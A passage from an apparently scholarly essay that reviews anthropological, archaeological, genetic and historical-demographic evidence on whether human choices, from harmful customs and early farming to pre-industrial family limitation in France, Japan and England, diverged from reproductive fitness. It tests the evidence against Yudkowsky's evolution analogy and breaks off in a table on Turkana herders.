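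qB > B − C, or q > 1 − C/B.

With B = 10 and C = 3, copying does better than trial and error as long as more than 70 percent of older people follow a useful custom. Copiers then become more common, so fewer people check customs for themselves and outdated customs persist longer. The process stops when 30 percent of older people follow a useless custom, because copying is then worth 7, the same as trial and error.

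In that model people copy at random, and the bad customs are useless rather than harmful. For a harmful custom to spread from a few people to many, others must copy it more often than its rivals. Boyd and Richerson (1976), in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, explained that this could happen because people can pass ideas to anyone but genes only to their children. Someone who teaches instead of raising a family, like the celibate priests they used as an example, may therefore leave few descendants but many followers.

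The condition is short. Suppose people learn a share m of their customs from non-parents, such as leaders and teachers, and the rest from parents. Followers of a rare custom have a fraction s fewer children than other people, but non-relatives copy them a fraction a more often. The custom spreads if

ma > (1 − m)s.

Suppose a custom leaves its followers with a fifth fewer children. If people learn a quarter of their customs from non-parents, it spreads only if others copy its followers more than 60 percent more often than they copy anyone else. If people learn three-quarters of their customs from non-parents, copying its followers 7 percent more often is enough.

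This implies that harmful customs were better contained in societies where children learned mostly from their parents. Among foragers, admired men also tended to have slightly more children, so people who copied them would often have copied whatever had helped them have those children. Priesthoods and schools weaken both safeguards. *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes Richerson and Boyd's later view that modern families became small partly because people learned more from non-parents.

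Culture can also change too fast for genes to respond. Iowa farmers took 13 years, from 1928 to 1941, to switch almost completely to hybrid maize, which yielded 20 percent more. A harmful custom that spread as quickly would reach nearly everyone within half a generation.

### How common were harmful customs?

Adaptationists have a general reply to Edgerton, which Boyd and Richerson call the "argument from natural origins" and Rogers (1988) sets out in *Does biology constrain culture*. If the customs people learned from one another tended to lower their fitness, selection would have changed or removed the capacity to learn them, so learned behaviour should tend to raise fitness.

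The argument holds for customs taken together but not for each custom. Boyd and Richerson's early model required culture as a whole to increase fitness on balance, but it allowed particular customs to settle far from what was best for the genes. Requiring a benefit on average is a weak constraint. If learning to hunt, cook and make shelter doubles the number of children a person can raise, people could lose a quarter of those children to harmful customs and still have 50 percent more than they would without culture.

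Micheletti and colleagues offer a stronger reply, that people drop or alter customs that don't benefit them. They suggest studying Protestants and Japanese Zen Buddhists, who gave up clerical celibacy. Younger brothers who leave a shared marriage when they can afford to also fit this reply. The Fore do not fit it well, since they continued the feasts while kuru was killing large numbers of women, and people can correct a custom only if they can see how it harms them.

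The cases described here can't show how often customs left people with fewer descendants, because anthropologists singled them out for appearing to do so. A fieldworker is more likely to write about a cannibal feast than about how people store yams. A fair estimate would start from a sample of societies and count all their customs. Šaffa and colleagues started from a sample to study one custom, celibacy, and found that it was rare. Their comparison of male with female celibacy covered only 44 societies.

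People who explain customs have an opposite bias, since a clever adaptationist can think of a benefit for almost anything. When Beall and Goldstein measured a loss from shared marriage, one critic suggested that the gain would appear in later generations, and another that the custom was good for the group. When the grandfathers' advantage in Gansu was no longer statistically significant, Micheletti and colleagues replied that their model predicts no advantage once the number of monks is stable. Their mathematics is correct, but it means that a gain and no difference both count as support for the theory, and only a clear loss would count against it.

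Making predictions in advance partly solves this problem. Šaffa and colleagues predicted that monks would be more common where the groom's family pays heavily for a marriage, and nuns where the bride's family does. Their analysis gave a 93 percent probability that the first pattern is real and 76 percent for the second. But they did not count grandchildren, and parents who cared only about saving money and keeping their land undivided would have produced the same patterns.

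## Skeletons, settlement dates and ancient DNA: the move to farming

Farming changed what people ate, how hard they worked, how close together they lived and what they died of. If any change before modern technology made what people pursued generally diverge from what served their fitness, farming is the most likely one. Researchers can't ask the first farmers what they wanted, but can study the bones, DNA and datable rubbish they left behind.

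### Health in bones and teeth

Early farmers' bones mostly point to worse health. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, cite skeletal signs of poor nutrition among early European farmers. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* links the new ways of living to a rise in infectious disease, much of it lethal. Women in early farming villages in central Europe ground grain by hand on stone querns, which, according to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, strained their arms more than modern athletes strain theirs.

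Archaeologists often take short skeletons as a sign of hunger or illness in childhood, but height can also reflect ancestry. Farmers from Anatolia moved into Europe and mixed with the foragers already there, and the two groups may have differed in height for genetic reasons. Akbari and colleagues found a large change over time in the genetic variants that predict height, but it vanished once they allowed for ancestry. If skeletons get shorter where farming arrived, part of the reason may be that different people had moved in.

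Tooth decay is a more direct sign of diet, because bacteria in the mouth turn sugar and starch into acid. *Earliest evidence of caries lesion in hominids reveal sugar-rich diet* reports that early modern humans rarely had tooth decay until late in the Old Stone Age. It became common about 10,000 years ago with farming, and far more common with industrial sugar.

Foragers' teeth could also decay badly if they ate enough starch. People who lived near the end of the last ice age at Taforalt, a cave in Morocco also known as the Grotte des Pigeons, had a surprising amount of tooth decay. *Dental Calculus Reveals Unique Insights into Food Items, Cooking and Plant Processing* reports that researchers attributed this to starchy wild foods. *Skeletal remains of a Pleistocene modern human (Homo sapiens) from Sulawesi* lists acorns and pine nuts as the main suspected sources, and adds that old adults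 at the site had lost 29 percent of their back teeth before they died. In *Isotopic evidence of high reliance on plant food*, Moubtahij, McCormack and colleagues (2024) confirmed from chemical traces that the people of Taforalt ate a lot of plants.

*Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* urges caution about reports of frequent tooth decay before farming, because not every hole in an ancient tooth is decay. Heavy wear also contributed to the tooth loss at Taforalt. Even if starch was the main cause, it probably reduced the number of descendants these people had only slightly. Older people, who had finished having children, lost the most teeth, and a good supply of acorns may have kept many children alive. Taforalt is therefore evidence that foragers' appetites could damage their health before anyone farmed, but not that those appetites lowered fitness. The oldest recorded decay in apes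 or humans is much older, in an ape that lived in Europe more than 11 million years ago.

### More births

Sicker parents might be expected to raise fewer children. Yet many archaeologists think that women had more births after farming began, largely because of a method that the French researcher Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel applied to cemeteries. It has three steps:

1. Count the skeletons of people who died between the ages of 5 and 19.
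2. Divide by the number who died at any age from 5 upwards. (Younger children's bones decay easily, and people often buried small children elsewhere.)
3. Compare this ratio in cemeteries from before and after farming arrived.

A rise in the ratio can mean that the young were more likely to die, but it can also mean that women were having more babies. Suppose that of every 100 children who reach the age of 5, 20 die at about 12 and 80 die at about 45. If the number of births stays the same each year, the ratio is 20 percent. Now suppose births grow by 1 percent a year. The people dying at 45 were born when there were 36 percent fewer births a year than today, and those dying at 12 when there were only 11 percent fewer. The cemetery therefore receives about 18 young people for every 51 older ones, and the ratio rises to 26 percent, although nobody's risk of dying at any age has changed.

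But the ratio would also be 26 percent if births stayed constant and 26 of the 100 children died young. Bocquet-Appel argued from records of pre-industrial populations that the ratio follows the birth rate much more closely than the death rate. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed a larger set of European cemeteries and again found that the share of young skeletons rose after farming arrived. That share also rose and fell with a separate measure of population, the number of radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites.

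One estimate puts the increase at two births per woman. Cereals probably helped, because mothers could wean babies onto them earlier and so conceive again sooner. Food and workload also affect fertility, and *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* reports that fertility often rises when women get labour-saving technology. Farming would have raised fertility by supplying more starch, but lowered it by requiring more labour.

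Among living peoples, the link between farming and higher fertility is weak. In *Reconstructing prehistoric demography*, Page and French discuss a comparison in which farmers averaged 6.6 births per woman and foragers 5.6. The comparison covered so few forager groups, and they varied so much, that it would usually have missed a real difference of that size. Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024) found in *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* that how women got their food helped to predict their fertility, but so did local conditions.

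### The Agta: worse health and more children

The best evidence that a way of life can bring both more illness and more descendants comes from the Agta, foragers in the northern Philippines. Some Agta move camp often, while others have settled in permanent houses and grow some crops. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, tested the blood of 345 Agta and recorded their births and child deaths.

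Settling was bad for health. People in large camps who seldom moved were about 2.8 times as likely to have signs of a viral infection in their blood, and people in permanent camps had more intestinal worms. Child mortality was 63 percent higher in permanent camps than in temporary ones. Even so, settled women had more births for their age and higher reproductive success, as did women who took part in farming.

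The extra births had to make up for many child deaths. If a quarter of children died in the mobile camps, about 41 percent would die in the permanent ones. A mobile woman with six births would then raise 4.5 children on average, and a settled woman would need 7.6 births to match her. Agta women could reach that number, since they averaged 7.7 births at the rates of 2013 and 2014, though that average includes both settled and mobile women.

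The University of Cambridge reports that Agta who took up farming worked about ten hours a week longer than their foraging neighbours, and that the increase fell mainly on women.

The Agta are an imperfect stand-in for the first farmers because they have long traded with farmers for rice, and governments and missionaries have pressed them to settle. Ross, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for Quantity-Quality Trade-Offs, Sex-Specific Parental Investment, and Variance Compensation*, describe the Agta they studied as colonised foragers whose birth and death rates were already in transition. The causation might also run the other way, because a woman with several small children has good reason to stop moving camp.

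If early farmers resembled the Agta, farming lowered their wellbeing while raising their fitness. This is the reverse of the modern pattern, in which people live long, comfortable lives and have few children. It also exposes a problem with the correlation standard. Most people want to be healthy, to have free time and to see their children live. In a district where half the families had settled, those with more of these things would have had fewer descendants, so someone surveying the district might conclude that human wants worked against fitness. Yet the families that settled would have chosen the way of life that left them the most descendants. They might have done so because they wanted rice or company, or because walking was hard with a baby, without foreseeing the worm infections.

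### Ten thousand years of slow growth

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly estimated that prehistoric Europeans who were farming, or taking it up, increased at about the same rate as foragers in Wyoming and Colorado. If farming let people raise more children, the European population should have grown faster. The estimates rely on radiocarbon dates. More people leave more charcoal and bone, so the number of dated remains from each period is a rough guide to population, after correcting for the greater chance that older remains have perished. From 7,900 dates, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly estimated that the foragers increased by 0.041 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago.

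This seems to contradict Downey and colleagues, who saw growth speed up after farming in the same kind of data. Populations probably grew quickly and then shrank, and an average over several thousand years hides both changes. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that the growth rate shifted considerably about 100 years after the first rice farming. In the central Mediterranean, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, settlement began to increase 8,100 years ago, peaked 600 years later and then declined for a millennium. Zahid and colleagues themselves say that the effects of farming could appear as short fluctuations, in which populations grew or shrank more than ten times as fast as the long-term rate.

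Small differences in long-term average growth rates also lead to large differences in population. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary*, cite estimates that the world's population rose from 4 million to 425 million between 7,000 and 500 years ago, which is 0.072 percent a year. At 0.04 percent a year, it would have reached only 54 million, about an eighth as many.

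Living foragers grow much faster than either. The five forager peoples in Gurven and Davison's main sample averaged 1.1 percent a year.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Increase over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1,700 years | 55 times |
| 0.072% | 960 years | 1,300 times |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 5 × 10²¹ times |
| 1% | 70 years | 1.6 × 10⁴³ times |

Four million people growing at 1 percent a year for 10,000 years would become about 7 × 10⁴⁹ people, about one for every two atoms in the Earth. So ancient foragers can't have sustained the growth rates that anthropologists have measured among living foragers.

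Gurven and Davison calculated what could have held back forager population growth. For the average forager people, births would have to fall from 6.2 per woman to 4.5, or life expectancy at birth from 30 years to about 21. Ordinary good and bad years would hardly slow growth, because birth and death rates would have to vary 32 times as much as they do between the peoples in the sample. Disasters alone would have to strike every 21 years, even if each one multiplied child deaths by five and adult deaths by 20 for a year. But if women had five births and ordinary mortality was 20 percent higher, one such disaster every 120 years would be enough. Gurven and Davison think this kind of combination is the most realistic explanation.

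On this view, living forager populations grow fast partly because anthropologists met them while they were recovering. Epidemics after contact with outsiders killed an average of about 30 percent of the people in affected Amazonian groups, and many of those groups are now growing quickly. The Hadza benefited when colonial rule stopped herders from invading their land. Disasters from outside may not be necessary. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* describes simulations in which foragers' numbers rise and fall simply because they deplete their food.

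None of this shows that ancient people chose badly. Suppose a band doubles over 70 years and then an epidemic kills half of its members, so that its long-term growth is zero. A mother who raised four children before the epidemic can expect to keep two, twice as many as a mother who raised two, but the band's growth rate doesn't reflect this difference. Page and French also doubt the old idea that foragers deliberately limited their numbers, for example by killing baby girls, because families who did so would have been outnumbered over time by newcomers who didn't.

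The booms and busts make the field tests of family size harder to interpret. Anthropologists found that Ache women would have left more descendants by having babies closer together, but they were studying a population during a period of growth. If large families lost a bigger share of their children in famines, wider spacing might have left more descendants over the whole cycle.

Farming probably raised fitness only for a while. Zahid and colleagues calculate that at foragers' death rates, 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04 percent, and 4.15 would double that rate. If farming women had two more births each and the population still grew so slowly in the long run, extra deaths must have cancelled out nearly all the gain. Once the land was full, the average farmer would have raised hardly more children than a forager had. But going back to foraging would not have helped her if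 too little wild land remained to feed a family.

### Bodies that caught up, and motives that left no trace

The best-known genetic response to farming is lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult. Most mammals lose this ability after weaning. Genetic variants that preserve it became common among several herding peoples, but in Europe they did so only thousands of years after people began milking animals. The delay is an example of adaptive lag, though people could reduce its effects by turning milk into cheese, which contains less of the sugar.

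Akbari and colleagues searched for other changes in the DNA of 15,836 people who had lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each variant, they tested whether the date when a person lived helped predict whether that person carried it, beyond what ancestry predicted. A steady trend of this kind is a sign of selection. They found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99 percent likely, and its typical strength was just under 1 percent per generation.

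Many of the strongest changes involve immunity, and selection on immune traits intensified in the Bronze Age, which began about 5,000 years ago. Variants for lighter skin also spread, perhaps because northern farmers got little vitamin D from their food or from winter sunlight. The genetic score that predicts body fat today fell by about one standard deviation over 10,000 years. Farmers may have needed stored fat less than foragers did to survive lean periods, but early farmers' skeletons show signs of hunger, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

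Farming populations sometimes evolved in ways that made them less suited to their food. One variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat damages the gut, rose from near zero to about 20 percent of gene copies in the last 4,000 years among people who ate wheat. It probably spread because it protected against some infection. The best genetic response to disease also kept changing. A variant that makes tuberculosis much more dangerous to people with two copies rose to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3 percent.

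These changes were slow: the predictor of body fat took more than 300 generations, compared with Laland and Brown's figure of one standard deviation in 25. The population may have been able to change faster if selection on fat had been stronger.

The count of 479 could be too high or too low. Only 18 of the 38 places in the genome that earlier scans had identified outside the main immune region passed Akbari and colleagues' test. But *The persistence and loss of hard selective sweeps amid admixture* suggests that mixing between populations has hidden some past selection. Most of this evidence also comes from one part of the world. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, from January 2026, has begun to compare regions where people took up farming independently.

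Bones and genes provide much less evidence about motives. Among the variants with the clearest signs of selection, Akbari and colleagues found no surplus of variants linked to psychiatric or behavioural traits. When they added up the effects of many weaker variants, they did find trends, including increases in the combinations that today predict higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher household income. Neolithic villages had no schools or salaries, so selection there can't have acted on schooling or income themselves. They also found selection against variants that today predict smoking. Because tobacco did not reach Europe until about 500 years ago, selection must have been acting on something else, which could have been anything from impulsiveness to lung health.

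The closest thing to a change in appetite is a variant of the gene *ADH1B*, which lowers the risk of alcoholism and spread under fairly strong selection. It makes the body convert alcohol more quickly into a toxic by-product, so drinking feels worse. If it spread because heavy drinkers raised fewer children, then a taste for alcohol was lowering people's fitness long before industrialization, and selection was already acting against it. But many variants affect several traits, and this one may have spread for a reason unrelated to drinking.

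## Population registers: small families and deadly cities before industry

Written records can sometimes show that a couple chose to stop at three children, which ancient DNA can't. In parts of Europe and Japan, these records go back centuries before the pill. If many couples in them were already keeping their families small, modern contraception wasn't necessary for human motives to stop serving reproductive fitness.

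### Counting children on paper

By the seventeenth century, the clergy in much of western Europe were recording baptisms, marriages and burials. The demographers Louis Henry in France and Tony Wrigley in England pioneered a way of grouping these entries by family. A researcher starts with a marriage, searches for the baptisms of the couple's children, and then looks for everyone's burial. This gives the mother's age at each birth and shows which children died. The work is so slow that Henry's figures cover only 40 parishes and Wrigley's only 26. Families who moved away are also missing from the count.

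Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, used family trees that amateurs had built from the same registers and posted online. Most family trees follow direct ancestors and leave out their brothers and sisters, which makes families look smaller than they were. Blanc therefore kept only people with a sibling recorded in the previous few generations, which left 31,553 people in France. Family sizes in these trees agree closely with census figures for the years when both exist.

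Wills record living children rather than births, because a man dividing his property usually named the children he still had. In *Malthus to Modernity*, Clark and Cummins collected 14,865 wills of Englishmen who died between 1500 and 1914. In some decades, more than 40 percent of the men who died in the counties they checked left a will that still exists, though poor men left fewer wills.

A small family may result from late marriage or poor health, so historians also need a way to detect deliberate stopping, and twins provide one. If twins arrive at the third birth, a couple who want four children will stop there and have no more than their neighbours, while a couple with no target will carry on and end up with about one child more. Clark, Cummins and Curtis (2020), in *Twins Support the Absence of Parity-Dependent Fertility Control in Pretransition Populations*, applied this test to three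 populations of western European descent from before their fertility declined, and found no sign of stopping. The test would not detect couples who spaced their births widely without having a target. But it suggests that most Europeans had natural fertility, and that groups who limited their families were exceptions.

### Early exceptions

The oldest suspected exception is the Roman upper class. The emperor Augustus penalised people who stayed unmarried or childless and rewarded parents of three, so he presumably thought the upper class was having too few children. But a law against something is weak evidence of how common it was, and no Roman registers survive from which to count families. Historians still disagree about whether there was "an ancient fertility transition", the question Caldwell (2004) raised in *Fertility control in the classical world*. Flemming (2020), in *Fertility control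 in ancient Rome*, points out that most of the methods Romans recommended were meant to help women conceive. Romans could also abandon an unwanted newborn, and a man without a son could adopt a grown man. Adoption could satisfy his wish for an heir to his name and property even if he left no biological descendants.

The evidence is firmer from the seventeenth century. Henry found that the leading families of Geneva were limiting their births by the end of that century. In 1986 the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci collected similar cases from aristocracies, Jewish communities and towns, and called them forerunners of the later decline in births.

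British nobles had few children on average, partly because they married late and many couples were childless. In ducal families, the average age at marriage rose from 17 to nearly 25 for women, and from 22 to 30 for men, between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries. About a quarter of the nobles who married had no children. Clark and Cummins cite research showing that the richest ducal families generally raised fewer surviving children than the English average from 1350 to 1729. These families had more of the wealth and rank people wanted than almost anyone else in the country, but this did not bring them more descendants.

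Vobecká (2013), in *Forerunners of the Fertility Transition*, studied Jews in Bohemia using data from the late eighteenth century onward. They limited births within marriage and had fewer children than both their Christian neighbours and Jews elsewhere in Europe. The usual explanation is that Jewish families were richer and better educated, and lost fewer babies. If fewer babies died, fewer births could leave as many survivors, with no loss of fitness. Derosas (2007), in *The Jewish Anticipation of Fertility Control in Nineteenth-Century Europe*, objects that other groups in similar circumstances had more children, and that Jewish communities differed widely among themselves. He suggests that belonging to a minority also mattered.

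### France

France was the first country where families shrank nationwide. Blanc dates the start of the decline to about 1760, before the French Revolution and long before most French people had anything to do with factories. Within 40 years, the average number of children per woman had fallen to three and a half, while Englishwomen were having almost six.

French couples limited births mainly by withdrawal, which the Bible mentions. Condoms of linen or animal gut existed but were expensive and rare. In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "nature gets cheated even in the villages".

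Blanc's explanation is that the Catholic Church lost influence over people's private lives. The clergy taught that withdrawal was a sin and that marriage was for having children. Over the eighteenth century, people in Provence gradually stopped using religious language in their wills and leaving money for perpetual masses for their souls. To compare regions, Blanc used the share of priests who refused the oath of loyalty that the revolutionary state demanded in 1791. The Church was probably still strong where many refused. After 1760, people born in those places had more children than people born elsewhere, though there had been no difference before.

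Places where the Church was weak could have differed in other ways, such as in their farming or local government, so Blanc compared people born in the same district whose parents had come from different ones. Those whose parents came from more religious districts had more children. This makes a purely local cause unlikely, but the parents could also have brought wealth or farming habits with them. Blanc's colleague Romain Wacziarg speculates that libertine novels helped too, according to UCLA Anderson Review, by spreading the idea that sex could be for pleasure. The Revolution's reform of inheritance seems to have kept the decline going but came too late to start it.

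It is harder to say whether the French fell below replacement. About half of all children died before the age of five, so a family with three and a half children would have had 1.75 survivors, too few to replace two parents. But the population grew from about 25 million in 1750 to about 29 million in 1800, so the true number of survivors must have been higher. Amateur genealogists may often miss babies who died, which would make the recorded families too small.

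The comparison between regions suggests that couples were leaving fewer descendants than they could have, even with fertility above replacement. Brittany stayed Catholic and kept its large families, and Blanc finds that the gap between Brittany and Provence was as wide as the gap between England and France. Bretons were not rich, so poverty alone did not force French couples to have small families.

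Wrigley (1985), in *The Fall in Marital Fertility*, argues that the first part of the French decline had much in common with the older European way of controlling population, in which people married late, or never, when they couldn't afford a household. If French couples were now doing within marriage what their grandparents had done by waiting to marry, they were using a new method to stay within the same limit on how many children their land could support. The loss of descendants would then be smaller than a comparison with England implies.

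### Eastern Japan

In parts of eastern Japan, couples in the eighteenth century raised only two or three children and killed other newborns. *Mabiki* (Drixler, 2013) describes how these parents believed they were acting responsibly towards the children they kept. The practice was common enough to shape whole villages, whereas a forager mother who killed a newborn because she was still nursing a toddler did so as an emergency measure.

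These villages probably fell below replacement. If couples raised two and a half children on average and a quarter of those died before they could marry, fewer than two would be left. Villages shrank, and so did whole domains, the territories that Japan's regional lords ruled. Famine and migration could also have caused this, but the lords evidently blamed infanticide, since they put up posters of child-murdering she-devils and offered to pay people to have more children.

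In the nineteenth century the population began to grow again as more parents reared all their children. By 1925, women in the same region were having nearly six children each. If their descendants could raise much larger families in the same villages, the earlier couples could probably have raised many more children than they did. But better harvests or new ways of earning a living may have since increased the number of children a family could support, so the later family sizes don't prove that an eighteenth-century couple could have fed six.

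### Wealth and survivors in England

Among most Englishmen, richer men still seem to have had more surviving children. In *Survival of the Richest*, Clark and Hamilton (2006) found that among men who left wills between 1585 and 1638, the richest had twice as many children as the poorest. Clark and Cummins later extended the comparison over several centuries. Among men who married before 1780, the richest tenth left 4.2 surviving children and the poorest tenth 2.4. Rich couples had more births because they had children closer together and continued to a later age. Better survival accounted for only a small part of the difference.

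Older men tend to have both more money and more children, but this explains little of why richer men had more surviving children. The richest tenth had 75 percent more surviving children than the poorest, and still had 60 percent more after Clark and Cummins adjusted for age at death.

de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2019), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, argue that such comparisons leave out too many people who never had children. They used Wrigley's 26 parishes to estimate four numbers for each class: the share of women who married, the share of wives who had a child, the births per mother, and the share of children who reached 15. Multiplying them gives the number of surviving children for each woman who reached adulthood, where two is roughly replacement.

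| Class | Women who married | Wives who had a child | Births per mother | Children who reached 15 | Survivors per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers and servants | 80% | 92% | 3.9 | 75% | 2.17 |
| Traders | 75% | 91% | 4.5 | 74% | 2.29 |
| Farmers | 84% | 87% | 4.1 | 75% | 2.26 |
| Merchants, professionals and gentry | 70% | 87% | 4.6 | 74% | 2.05 |

If all classes had married and become mothers at the same rate, the top class would have had 2.27 survivors per woman and labourers 1.98. The top class lost this lead because so many of its daughters never married. The middle class of traders and farmers actually did best, though only its lead over the top class is statistically significant. However, de la Croix and colleagues could identify lifelong single women only if they were baptised and buried in the same parish, and more than half of daughters moved away. If rich girls usually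 left home to marry, the sample would overstate how many stayed single. The researchers looked for this pattern among brides who moved into the parishes they studied and did not find it.

The wills seem to contradict them, because only about 12 percent of the richest men had apparently never married, against about 20 percent of the poorest. This may be partly because a will records how rich a man was when he died, while de la Croix and colleagues grouped women by their fathers' class. A gentleman's younger son who inherited nothing and died a bachelor would count as poor in the wills, but his unmarried sister would count as upper class in de la Croix and colleagues' study. So becoming or staying rich may have been associated with having more children, even though being born into the upper class was not.

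England may also have been unusual. Dribe and Oris summarized studies of historical populations and found that, before the fertility decline, people of higher status had more children in some places but not in others.

Rich Englishmen quickly lost their reproductive advantage. Among men who married after 1780, rich and poor alike left about 3.2 surviving children. Births per marriage fell from 5.8 to 4.2 among the richest third and rose slightly among the poorest third. Later marriage can't explain the fall, since brides of rich men would have had to marry at least three years later, and Clark and Cummins estimate that they married less than half a year later. Rich couples must have been spacing their births more widely or stopping sooner. They stayed well above replacement, but left about a fifth fewer surviving children than rich couples had before. Their fertility fell a century before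 that of the rest of England, without any new contraceptive that could explain the change.

### Younger sons and nuns

Rich families with many surviving children soon have more sons than estates. *Parental Investment and Elite Family Structure in Preindustrial States* (Boone, 1986) traces this process among the Portuguese nobility, using genealogies of more than 3,700 people from the 25 highest noble houses, born between about 1380 and 1580. The number of noblemen grew much faster than that of titles. Families increasingly left the estate to one son, sent his brothers to fight in Morocco or India, and put daughters in convents.

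| Generation | Grown children per man | Men with no grown children | Their grown daughters who became nuns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.25 | 28% | 8% |
| Second | 3.36 | 28% | 16% |
| Third | 3.17 | 34% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2.03 | 47% | 34% |
| Fifth | 1.51 | 61% | 41% |

By the fifth generation, the men of these houses were no longer replacing themselves. The fall may look steeper than it was, because Portuguese records would have missed many of the children soldiers fathered overseas.

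Boone argues that favouring one son served the family line. About a third of noble children died before adulthood, so parents needed many births to be sure of an heir, but dividing the estate among all the survivors would have ruined the family. His figures allow a rough check. First-born sons had 3.10 grown children on average, second sons 2.30 and third sons 1.86, or 7.26 between them. Dividing the estate equally would have produced more only if the three brothers then averaged more than 2.42 each. Sons of ordinary landed nobles averaged 2.54, and sons of men without titles or land averaged 1.52. Equal shares would therefore have produced more grown children if a third of the estate was enough to keep each brother among the landed nobility. A great family might have managed that once, but a second division among three sons would have left each with a ninth. Favouring one son could well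 have been the better choice over several generations, though Boone did not compare families that divided their land with families that kept it whole.

Sending daughters to convents is harder to explain this way. A noblewoman who married had 3.5 grown children on average, and even one who married an untitled man had 2.6. Parents who sent a daughter to a convent gave up those grandchildren to save a dowry. They would have had as many grandchildren only if the money gave her brothers at least that many extra children between them, which is about what a brother gained by marrying at all. More than 40 percent of the men in the fifth generation never married, so there were plenty of noble bachelors for these women.

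A father might have replied that a poor marriage would disgrace the family and spoil his other children's prospects, or that an untitled soldier couldn't support a wife. Both may be true, but if families refused such matches mainly to protect their rank, their desire for status left them with fewer descendants four centuries before the pill. The convents differ in this way from the Tibetan monasteries, where the brothers of monks seem to have had more children.

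### Cities that buried more people than they baptised

Many early modern cities recorded more deaths than births year after year and kept their size only because people moved in. Crowding and dirty water spread infection, and small children were more likely to die in towns than in the countryside. London's population doubled in the seventeenth century despite extremely high death rates.

People moved to cities for work, training and independence. Around 1700, about 9 percent of young Englishmen were apprentices in London, and 60 percent of those had come from elsewhere. They knew something of the danger, since London published weekly counts of its burials. But an apprentice could see the wages and the shops, and would have struggled to work out how much moving would reduce the number of children he was likely to raise.

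In 1978 the historian Allan Sharlin argued that the burial counts made cities look deadlier for their families than they were. According to the encyclopedia entry *Cities, Demographic History of*, he thought that a city's permanent residents may have been replacing themselves. In his view, temporary migrants skewed the counts because they were mostly unmarried workers, who added to the deaths but hardly at all to the births.

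An invented city of 100,000 illustrates the arithmetic. It has 60,000 permanent residents, with 36 births and 34 deaths a year per thousand, and 40,000 unmarried servants and apprentices, with no births and 30 deaths per thousand. Its registers will show 2,160 births and 3,240 deaths a year, or three burials for every two baptisms, even though the permanent residents are growing in number.

If Sharlin's objection is right, the city's families may have replaced themselves, but moving there could still have lowered a migrant's reproductive fitness. If a labourer's daughter could expect 2.17 surviving children in the countryside, and one in six girls who went to London as servants died before she could marry, the other five would have to raise 2.6 each to match that average, in a place where more children died. Some migrants did not stay, and a large minority of apprentices went home after their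 training, perhaps with enough money to marry sooner. Other migrants had so little at home that they might never have married there. To measure how moving affected reproduction, historians would need to compare migrants with brothers and sisters who stayed, but people who left a parish disappear from its registers.

Industry seems to have reduced this problem. In *Killer Cities and Industrious Cities*, Gindelsky and Jedwab (2022) collected birth and death rates for 142 large cities between 1700 and 1950. During the Industrial Revolution, deaths fell faster than births, and cities in industrialising countries grew more from their own births than before. Moving to a city for higher wages was probably worse for a young person's fitness in 1650 than in 1900.

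### How many people, and what changed?

Before 1800, only a small part of the world's population was limiting births on a scale that historians can detect. France had about 29 million people, eastern Japan a few million, and the early elites and minorities far fewer. Together they were perhaps one in 30 people worldwide, and this includes regions such as Brittany where families stayed large. Of the larger groups, only the eastern Japanese clearly fell below replacement. City life affected more people, but even in Europe only about a tenth of the population lived in towns of 10,000 or more in 1800.

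Deliberately small families seem to have come late for ordinary people, as Yudkowsky's account requires. The French decline in family size began about 250 years ago, in the last 0.5% of the 50,000 years he considers. Small families began earlier among the nobility, which fits his account less well.

The evidence gives less support to his emphasis on technology. The demographer Ansley Coale proposed that couples limit their families only when they regard the number of children as something to decide, see an advantage in having fewer, and know a method that works. French and Japanese couples had methods that were centuries old. In France, the first of these conditions seems to have changed, as people stopped leaving the matter to God and the Church. Incentives mattered too. Blanc found that the Church's loss of influence made more difference in densely populated places, where couples probably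 had more reason to want small families. No one has shown why rich English couples changed their minds around 1780, but one possible reason is that educated children had better prospects.

The French case fits Yudkowsky's claims about reflection and culture much better than his claims about contraception. The Japanese case fits less well because the change later reversed. Officials and moralists spent decades persuading parents that a newborn was already a person, lords paid for births, and families grew again while Japan industrialised.

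## Comparisons across the arrival of industrial goods and contraception

Most people in rich countries today have safer food, better medicine and even smaller families than the villagers of eighteenth-century France or Japan. If Yudkowsky is right, the gap between the number of children people could raise and the number they do raise should now be far wider than ever before. Researchers can study what industrial life changed by comparing closely related people who live differently, such as herders and their relatives in the city, because their ancestry is roughly the same. They can also follow one people, or one set of families, through the change. Both methods are limited because people partly choose whether to move to a city or use contraception, and those who do may have been different to begin with.

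### Herders who moved to the city

The Turkana herd camels, cattle and goats in the desert of north-western Kenya, and traditionally get 62 percent of their calories from milk. In recent decades some have stopped herding but stayed in the area, while others have moved to cities in central Kenya. Lea, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health*, studied 1,226 adults from all three groups. They took ten measurements, including blood pressure, blood sugar and waist size, and calculated the share of each person's results that American health bodies would treat as a sign of disease.

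| Group | Results in the disease range | Women who often use sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Herders | 4.0% | 3% |
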